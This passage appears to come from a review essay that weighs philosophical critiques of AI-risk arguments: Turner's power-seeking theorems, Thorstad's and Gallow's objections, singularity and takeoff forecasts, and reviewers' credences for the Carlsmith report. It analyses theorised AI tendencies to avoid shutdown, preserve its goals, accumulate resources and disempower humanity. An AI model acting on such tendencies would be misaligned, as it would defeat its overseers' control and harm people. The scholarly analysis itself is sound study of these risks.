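Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. They acknowledged that real AI systems rarely learn optimal policies, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also did not yet understand when, or why, an agent seeking power in their sense would disempower others. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but it does not address whether counting permutations is a good guide to what goals an AI system will have.

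### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

He calls his first challenge "premise shifting". The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and they give no reason to expect an AI system to try to disempower humanity in the first place. If a system were already trying, they would help to answer someone who thinks people could stop it by switching it off.

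Thorstad considers two arguments that might fill the gap and finds both inadequate. The first is that an agent that likes to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can. But disempowering people might also close off options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with, and an agent might value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the agents in the model do seek power. But power in the model only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues largely concede this point in their admission about disempowerment.

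The second challenge, "threat durability", is about whether the threat has an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and does nothing there but something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

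If we replace shutdown in the small example with ten equivalent harmless states, there are twelve end states with twelve different rewards. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them, so a harmless state is best in 10 of 12 equally likely cases, whereas the single shutdown state was best in 2 of 6. We have only divided the harmless outcomes more finely, without making the agent any safer or changing the rooms on the left and right.

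Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the agent would go into Dreamland, developers have a simple way to make it safe. If it would instead notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. That would also apply to the number of states outside shutdown, on which the original argument depended.

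Dreamland seems very hard to build for a real AI system, because it would have to offer at least as many distinct outcomes as the world outside. This makes it a poor safety measure, but a defender of the theorems cannot defend the counting argument just by pointing this out. The defender still has to explain why some differences between outcomes should count and others should not.

Thorstad's third challenge is that permutations of an agent's values are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of them would favour something else. The theorems are relevant to its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of those permutations.

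Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but Thorstad does not think he came close to being that person. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to become a criminal, even though helping would come out best in a smaller share of the permutations. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would be best in only 6 of the 24 permutations, and with 96 further crimes it would be best in one out of a hundred.

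Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies in his 2024 working paper that this difficulty has to be argued for, and that a theorem which assumes nothing about the designers cannot provide that argument.

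I would go only part of the way with Thorstad here.

 

His comparison works if training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shaped his. Experiments in which a little narrow training made GPT-4o broadly misaligned suggest that training may be less reliable. But this evidence is about training, and it is just as worrying without any proofs about permutations.

Turner's later position is closer to the critics' than the title of the 2021 paper might suggest. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argues that there is no good evidence that future language models will become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He does worry about people directing AI agents to carry out huge projects, governments misusing AI, and power concentrating in opaque automated systems and among their owners.

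### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents those desires as numbers measuring how much Sia likes each complete way the world could turn out, and Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value by those numbers. Gallow then picks the numbers at random, subject to three conditions. Every outcome's number has the same average, is as likely to fall above that average as the same distance below it, and is independent of the numbers for other outcomes.

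Gallow doubts that real AI systems would have random desires, since training a system for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task. He assumes random desires anyway because Bostrom's argument starts from the idea that a superintelligence could want almost anything.

In a single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, Sia is slightly biased towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has a certain outcome, its value to Sia is a single random number. If the outcome depends on a coin toss, the act's value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme, just as two dice average six less often than one die shows a six. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of Sia choosing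 each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

A second bias appears when Sia makes a series of decisions. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so on the first day it will wait nine times out of ten. In general, Sia tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. This agrees with what Turner and colleagues found about keeping options open.

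The third bias Gallow finds in Sia is towards keeping its current desires. If Sia keeps them, it can later choose the outcome it now likes best, whereas if it changes them, its future self will choose by the new ones. In a simple case with two prizes, where keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves only one, Sia keeps them about two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

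Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot predict what it will choose afterwards. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Playing keeps more options open, so an agent with random desires is more likely to risk death by playing than to take the safe option.

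The three biases also don't clearly make Sia a threat to people. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. Such a world might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Even a real bias may be tiny. Gallow points out that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that finding out what AI systems will want takes empirical work.

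The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point, and add that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. For instance, states seek power but do not destroy all their competitors. The three philosophers think the strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

### Whether the models leave out the actions that matter

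A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of Gallow's paper, objected that none of his models includes anything like improving technology or gathering resources, which would put an agent in a better position later. Gallow proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. But the commenter wanted to know whether Sia's best plan would *begin* with improving its technology. If most plans begin that way, the best one probably does too, even if every plan is equally likely to be the best.

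The commenter proposed a model in which the agent can make small changes to the world, or first develop technology that makes every later change ten times as large. In a simpler version, an agent has ten moves along a line and wants to get as close as it can to a target between −100 and 100. Each move covers up to one unit, but the agent can spend the first move on a tool that lets every later move cover up to ten. It can travel 10 units without the tool and 90 with it, so the tool is better for every target more than 10 units away, which is 90% of them.

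Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply in such cases. Plans that gain power early may be more numerous, which favours them, but they may also be less predictable, which counts against them. He said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that the technology would still be worth having even if one removed both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

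The disagreement depends heavily on Gallow's condition that Sia's liking for one outcome reveals nothing about its liking for others. Under that condition, a plan that starts with the tool has no advantage, because how much Sia likes each complete history of the world is a separate random number. The agent on the line, by contrast, likes being 49 units along almost as much as being 50, so being able to travel further gives it a better chance of reaching somewhere it likes. Another commenter thought that real agents would strongly violate Gallow's condition, since we should expect them to value similar outcomes similarly.

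That is a good objection to Gallow, but it is also a problem for Turner. If agents value similar outcomes similarly, the tool becomes attractive, but ten sheep-counting states no longer count as ten separate reasons to enter Dreamland, and the many ways of not being shut down may not count separately either. Each result follows from an assumption about which goals are likely, which the theorems do not supply. The same commenter, who agreed with Gallow's conclusion, argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often actual training produces them. Tarsney similarly finds that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals.

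### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a problem that comes before any of the mathematics. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin argues that the best accounts of what it means to promote a goal undermine this argument.

The natural definition, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, needs a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing cannot be that baseline. Suppose that Artie has applied for a job and will get it as long as he does not pester the department. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin shows that other fixed baselines fail in similar ways. He instead compares actions directly, so that one action promotes a goal *rather than* another if it gives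 a better chance of success.

In Sharadin's example, Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett unless those are his only choices. Likewise, extreme resources are better than no resources for almost any goal, but an AI system will seldom have to choose between the two. The worrying claim is that extreme resources are better than *moderate* ones for almost any goal, which Sharadin thinks is plainly false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

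Sharadin also considers accounts on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to matching it. On these accounts, an agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes that goal by counting 99% of them. He argues that these accounts do not support Bostrom's conclusion either.

The obvious reply is that some goals have no upper limit. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use another computer. Even the gum-buyer could spend a fortune to make it slightly more certain that nothing goes wrong, and an agent that cared about nothing else might do so. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to believe most of a superintelligence's goals would be like this, and that anyone who assumes it is no longer arguing from ignorance about what the agent wants. He also suspects that such reasons for gathering resources, where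 they exist, are usually very weak. That seems right for an agent with many concerns, but it is less clear for one with a single overriding goal, which would have nothing to outweigh even a very weak reason.

### How far the Carlsmith report depends on the theorems

The Carlsmith report relies on an informal argument rather than on theorems of this kind. Its main reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power is that power is useful for achieving objectives, almost by definition. Thorstad classes the report's case as an informal argument from misalignment and discusses the theorems separately. Someone who rejects every theorem in this literature therefore has no reason to change Carlsmith's credences, unless the theorems had persuaded them to raise those credences.

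Gallow also argues against a stronger claim than Carlsmith makes. He takes Carlsmith to conclude that humanity's disempowerment is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent agent. But Carlsmith's figures give a probability of disempowerment of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10%, if people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. That estimate could be correct even if disempowerment is not the default outcome.

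Sharadin's question is harder for Carlsmith to set aside because it applies to informal arguments as much as to formal ones. Power may be useful for almost any objective, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires systems to seek enough of it to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Whether an AI system would seek that much depends on its objectives and what else it cares about, neither of which can be determined from the definition of power.

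## Objections to forecasts of rapid AI progress

The case for AI risk also depends on how soon and how quickly people will build AI systems capable of taking control of the future. Academic philosophers have written much less about this than about power-seeking. David Wallace gave the Carlsmith report's timeline premise a probability of only 10%, but no academic philosopher appears to have published a detailed critique of Cotra's timeline report or Davidson's takeoff report. The best-known objections to Cotra's report came from engineers, bloggers and forecasters.

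Many people relied on Cotra's report for their views on AI timelines. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a 2023 survey in which respondents named Cotra's report as a source of those views more often than anything except their own judgement.

The closest thing to a philosophical critique is a more general argument against runaway AI growth in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He mentions Cotra once, in a list of people who argue for AI risk without assuming runaway growth. He also cites a 2021 report by Davidson as an example of a growth model that allows for ideas getting harder to find. He does not discuss Davidson's 2023 takeoff report, although Davidson commented on a draft of the paper.

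### What Thorstad means by a singularity

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology. Such a hypothesis is a prediction that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a radical break in human history. Thorstad focuses on the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that, because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

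Accelerating growth is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because even exponential growth does not accelerate on the usual way of measuring growth rates. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, but its percentage growth rate would stay the same. Most models of a singularity assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

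The growth also has to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity in 2026, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the date as Friday 13 November. Population growth slowed long before then. In a forum comment, Thorstad allows that one or a few sudden leaps could produce superintelligence without a long period of acceleration. He thinks this claim is harder to defend, and it no longer relies on each system building a better one.

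The break in history must also be enormous. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is coherent and that AI may come close to the human level. A reader could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to take over a large share of human work.

### His reasons for doubt

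Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary should start with a low credence that only very strong evidence can raise. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. But between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more money and people. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, since the easy discoveries run out whether humans or AI systems are looking for them.

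Bottlenecks can also limit overall progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the last tenth, the program becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mining, power generation and new factories, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits also constrain hardware, since the best transistors are only about ten atoms across and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

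His remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

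Thorstad's claim that intelligence has grown slowly is the weakest of his reasons, because the apparent rate of growth depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Without a unit of intelligence, it is hard to say whether such progress is linear or exponential. Thorstad asks his opponents to supply a suitable measure, but his own claim requires one too.

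### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent can always design a successor that is at least 10% better again, the improvements never tail off. As evidence, Chalmers argues that Alan Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

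Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He readily accepts that the thesis held then, but a singularity requires it to hold through many rounds of improvement, which one early case can't show. He also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ.

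Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He treats the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into designing a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a system with intelligence *I* works on improving itself, its effort might be proportional to *I*. With constant recalcitrance, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, equaling 1/*I*, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to *I*².

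Bostrom supports this assumption with history, arguing that if roughly constant human effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity shows, and that doubling a chip's capacity does not double its intelligence. This is Thorstad's most effective reply, because the history Bostrom cites supports the opposite assumption.

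Bostrom has other reasons to expect easy progress. People might run AI systems on better hardware, train them on the whole Library of Congress, or simplify a computer emulation of a human brain to make it run faster. Thorstad agrees that these steps would help, but says Bostrom gives no reason to think they would help enough, or for long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight could be enough, which Thorstad treats as a hope rather than evidence.

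### How progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Progress may not slow down even if research gets harder, because the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. This possibility matters a great deal if AI systems are doing the research.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the first doubling of their ability takes 12 months. After each doubling they can do twice as much research per month, so the time the next doubling takes is half the previous time multiplied by the factor by which the difficulty has increased.

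| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.75 months | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Three times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 113 years |

In the row for "1.5 times as much", ideas get steadily harder to find, but each doubling still takes a quarter less time than the one before. An endless series of doublings would therefore take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition for a mathematical singularity in such a process. The times between improvements must add up to a finite total, while the improvements themselves add up to infinity. A real series would stop long before infinity, but ten doublings are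 already a thousandfold increase.

Growth economists write the same idea as an equation, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* applies to AI software:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. If AI does the research and *E* grows in proportion to *A*, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. In the table, λ is 1 and β ranges from 0 in the top row to about 1.6 in the bottom row.

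Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips suggests that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that β is at least as large as λ, which he would need to show to rule out acceleration.

His point about bottlenecks may be more damaging. The table treats labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if only the software improves. If labour can easily substitute for computing power, runaway growth requires λ to be larger than β, as before. If it can't, additional researchers soon have too few computers to be of much use, and runaway growth is possible only if β is negative, which means that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whether runaway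 growth is possible therefore depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for computing power, which Thorstad does not estimate.

### Whether the argument reaches Davidson's model

Davidson's assumption about diminishing returns is in the part of his model that converts research spending and labour into better hardware and software. Doubling the number of researchers need not double progress, and he uses historical data to estimate how much progress it would produce. The model therefore already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Whether growth accelerates depends on the size of the returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence about software research as mixed, but cites Davidson's report to support the claim that the returns could be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

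Much of Thorstad's argument does not apply to this model. Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is only about 13 doublings. His main forecast ends when AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, which does not require a machine that surpasses us as much as we surpass mice. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he predicts significantly superhuman systems within another year.

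In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson explains that AI capabilities rise continuously with the computing power used in training, so his model doesn't depend on a sudden leap either. He measures capability by the share of tasks that AI can do, so he doesn't need to claim that doubling the computing power doubles the intelligence. He has to guess how much more computing power the hardest tasks require, and his very wide range shows how uncertain that guess is.

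Bottlenecks are a better objection here too. Davidson allows for delays in building chip factories, but he admits leaving out data and delays in deployment, which could make the period much longer than his three years. A critic would have to change the numbers in the model or add the missing factors to find out how much longer. Thorstad's paper was not written for that purpose and gives no alternative figures.

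### Two kinds of growth

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a similar objection in May 2024 in the discussion beneath Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. Sevilla, who had read only the summary, cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showing that hyperbolic growth can occur even when returns to research diminish strongly. He said standard economic models predict such growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers.

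Thorstad replied that diminishing returns are "of course" not a decisive obstacle. He had offered them as one of five reasons for doubt, and he wanted to see an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. When Sevilla pressed him on economic models, Thorstad answered that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He was willing to leave the economic question to economists, who he said generally consider the idea fringe. He suggested that Epoch publish in a leading economics journal if it wanted to change their minds, which fits his view that serious work on these questions should go through peer review.

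Another participant, Matthew Barnett, could not see the distinction, because economists generally believe that technological innovation is the main cause of long-term growth. But an economy could grow very fast because it had billions of AI workers, even if none of them were much more intelligent than a person. Riley Harris, who wrote the summary, added that an AI system might be able to do most jobs without being able to overpower everyone.

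The distinction limits how far Thorstad's paper applies to the Open Philanthropy reports. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in the same discussion that "singularity" should mean tenfold economic growth within a decade. That is about 26% a year, within the 20–30% range Cotra used to define transformative AI. If Thorstad leaves growth of this kind to economists, he is also leaving the main claim of Cotra's report to them.

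### Whether the risk needs a singularity

Other defenders of the singularity hypothesis have adopted a more modest version. The academic paper *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

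In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that people had begun to defend a "weak" hypothesis that AI will improve, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or far beyond human level. He called this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from earlier claims.

Thorstad is right about the history. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all had something much more dramatic in mind than steady progress, so evidence for steady progress does not vindicate them. But the newer claim could still be true, and its name has no bearing on how dangerous AI would be. The complaint also doesn't fit *Rebooting the singularity* very well, since that paper defends the strong version too, with evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that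 Epoch and some people at Open Philanthropy had tried to build counter-models, but said he more often got other kinds of response.

Thorstad commends the Carlsmith report for not relying on a singularity, but he argues that anyone who gives up the singularity has more to prove. If AI improves slowly, other companies and governments have time to compete with the leading system, and people have time to react. If AI is less powerful, someone has to explain how abilities such as hacking and persuasion would be enough to disempower humanity. And if the danger is further off, research done today may be useless for the systems that eventually cause it.

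These demands are fair, but they count less against Davidson's forecast than against a forecast of steady progress over many decades. A three-year takeoff would leave governments very little time to respond, even if AI never became a thousand times more intelligent than people.

### "AI 2027"

In the same interview, Thorstad criticised the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. *AI 2027* predicted that the effect of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project is separate from Open Philanthropy, and without evidence that the foundation paid for the scenario, it does not belong with the foundation's reports on similar topics.

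Thorstad said he was "pretty disheartened" by the scenario because he thought its authors were capable of better work. They had brought in a blogger to help turn their research into a story, which he thought had spread widely without many people examining the arguments. When he examined them, he found that much of the necessary research had not been done and that the rest was not good enough to establish the conclusions. He also worried about using a vivid story to persuade people, because readers who have not studied the reasoning are unlikely to notice if the story is wrong.

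The authors do not appear to have answered him. They did answer a pseudonymous blogger who had examined their timeline model in detail. They admitted some mistakes and paid the blogger $500, but still thought superhuman AI programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The title of *AI 2027* caused some confusion about what the forecasters predicted. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* pointed out that they gave median dates of 2028, 2030 or 2033 for a superhuman coder. One of the people involved replied that 2027 was roughly the single most likely year for each timelines forecaster. Both statements can be true, because a long tail of later dates makes the median later than the most likely year.

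The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's dates now look too late because she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, not because she overlooked a singularity. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes John Crox's 2025 comparison of her and Davidson's assumptions with what had happened since. Both had roughly the right figures for company spending and the price of computing power, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a paper about image recognition,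 and had told readers that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model.

This and some smaller errors meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

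In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one defender of Open Philanthropy says Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the help that AI would give to AI research, and credits Davidson with correcting this. But Scott Alexander's figures suggest that this omission explains little of the error up to early 2026, when he wrote that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect.

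None of this refutes Thorstad's paper. Growth of 10.7-fold a year is extremely fast, but it is exponential, with no acceleration in the growth rate. Part of the increase also came from companies spending more, as with Moore's law. But the record shows that his reasons for doubt are a poor guide to the speed of progress over a decade. Ideas may well have become harder to find after 2020, but algorithms still improved much faster than two Open Philanthropy researchers had expected.

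According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the dates under discussion for human-level AI in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false, but his view is compatible with any of these dates. AI could match human experts at every task and still fall far short of the machine that Chalmers compared to a human among mice.

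## The probabilities the reviewing philosophers gave

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of the Carlsmith report for probabilities as well as comments. Twelve reviewers allowed the foundation to publish their reviews. Carlsmith posted ten of them, with some replies, in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and added the other two in October 2022 and July 2023. Four of the twelve are the academic philosophers Levinstein, Tarsney, Wallace and Thorstad. Levinstein's overall probability is about half a million times higher than Thorstad's.

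Open Philanthropy told the reviewers that it wanted only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim". It admitted that the claims were imprecise, but preferred even rough probabilities to words such as "plausible". Garfinkel also found it hard to put a number on the central claim because he was unsure what would count as disempowerment. Small differences between the reviewers' probabilities therefore mean very little.

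### Four sets of credences

The table gives each philosopher's credences beside Carlsmith's own. As in his report, each credence assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Levinstein | Tarsney | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 55% | 10% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
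| 3. Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4. High-impact failures: power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 80% | none given | 98% |
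| Total | 5% | 12% | 3.5% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Levinstein gave the highest total of the four, although most of his comments are reasons to expect less danger. According to Carlsmith's summary, he wanted the report to say more about whether well-behaved AI systems could keep misaligned ones in check, and about human advantages other than intelligence. He also pointed out that people are not especially power-seeking, and that AI systems might gain power because people chose to give it to them. His review was the last to appear, in July 2023, and by then Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%.

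Tarsney came closest to Carlsmith's original figure. He was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, and he gave the final premise a probability of 80%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. The lower number may partly reflect his view that, in some scenarios where AI systems take power, people perhaps should already have given it to them. In those scenarios, the loss of human control might not be such a bad outcome.

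Wallace's 2% is mostly a judgement about timing, because he gave the first premise 10%. He also suspected that anyone who knew how to build such a system would have to understand a lot about its goals, and he doubted that developers would teach it those goals by a method as crude as feeding it training data. This is a reason for optimism about alignment, and his 30% on the alignment premise is a little below Carlsmith's 40%.

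But Wallace was not optimistic about what would happen if APS systems did become possible. If premise 1 is assumed to be true, multiplying his credences in premises 2 to 5 gives a 17% chance of disempowerment by 2070. Levinstein's credences also give 17%, while Carlsmith's and Tarsney's both give about 8%. Wallace's figure is therefore about twice Carlsmith's, even though Carlsmith's overall probability, which includes premise 1, is more than double Wallace's.

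Thorstad had no such doubts about timing. He gave 75% on timelines, higher than Carlsmith's figure, and agreed that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe. He objected to the steps in between. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, which became the main theme of his later papers, and was sceptical that any disempowerment would be permanent. He also asked for more clarity about what counts as agentic planning and how much a system must understand to be strategically aware.

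Garfinkel also found the concept of planning unclear, and used AlphaGo as an example in the discussion beneath *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, normally simulates possible continuations before it moves. One could remove the simulation and have it choose a move from its training alone, in which case more time would not improve the move. Garfinkel thought this version did not plan in any strict sense. Carlsmith answered that he meant planning in a looser sense, which requires only that something like simulation happens inside the system and helps determine what it does. Two reviewers who expect the same machines could therefore give different credences for APS systems because they define planning differently.

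None of the four philosophers appears to have published revised probabilities since, although Tarsney and Thorstad have both written more papers on power-seeking.

### Where Levinstein and Thorstad disagree

Both totals are products of the credences for each premise, so dividing Levinstein's credence for a premise by Thorstad's shows how much their disagreement about it contributes to the gap.

| Premise | Levinstein | Thorstad | Levinstein ÷ Thorstad |
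|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| Incentives | 65% | 20% | 3.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 0.1% | 650 |
| High-impact failures | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 98% | 0.9 |
| All six | 11.4% | 0.000022% | about 517,000 |

Thorstad's and Levinstein's estimates differ by a factor of 65,000 on alignment difficulty and disempowerment combined, but by a factor of only 8 on the other four premises combined. If Thorstad had accepted Levinstein's 65% for alignment difficulty and kept his other credences, his total would have been about 0.014%. Accepting Levinstein's 50% for disempowerment as well would have raised it to 1.4%, which is near Wallace's figure.

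Splitting the argument into premises shows where the philosophers disagreed, which their overall probabilities alone do not. One philosopher gave 12% and another gave 0.00002%, but they had the same answer about how soon powerful AI would arrive. They disagreed about whether it would be hard to build APS systems that do not seek power, and about whether people could recover after some APS systems had done great damage.

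The table also shows how much the total depends on the lowest numbers in it. Most people would struggle to say how the evidence for a 1% credence differs from the evidence for a 0.1% credence, but Thorstad's choice between them changes his total tenfold. He could have written 1% for alignment difficulty and 5% for disempowerment without changing a word of his comments on the report, and his total would have been a hundred times higher. Raising Levinstein's 65% for alignment difficulty to 100% would only increase his total from 11.4% to 17.6%.

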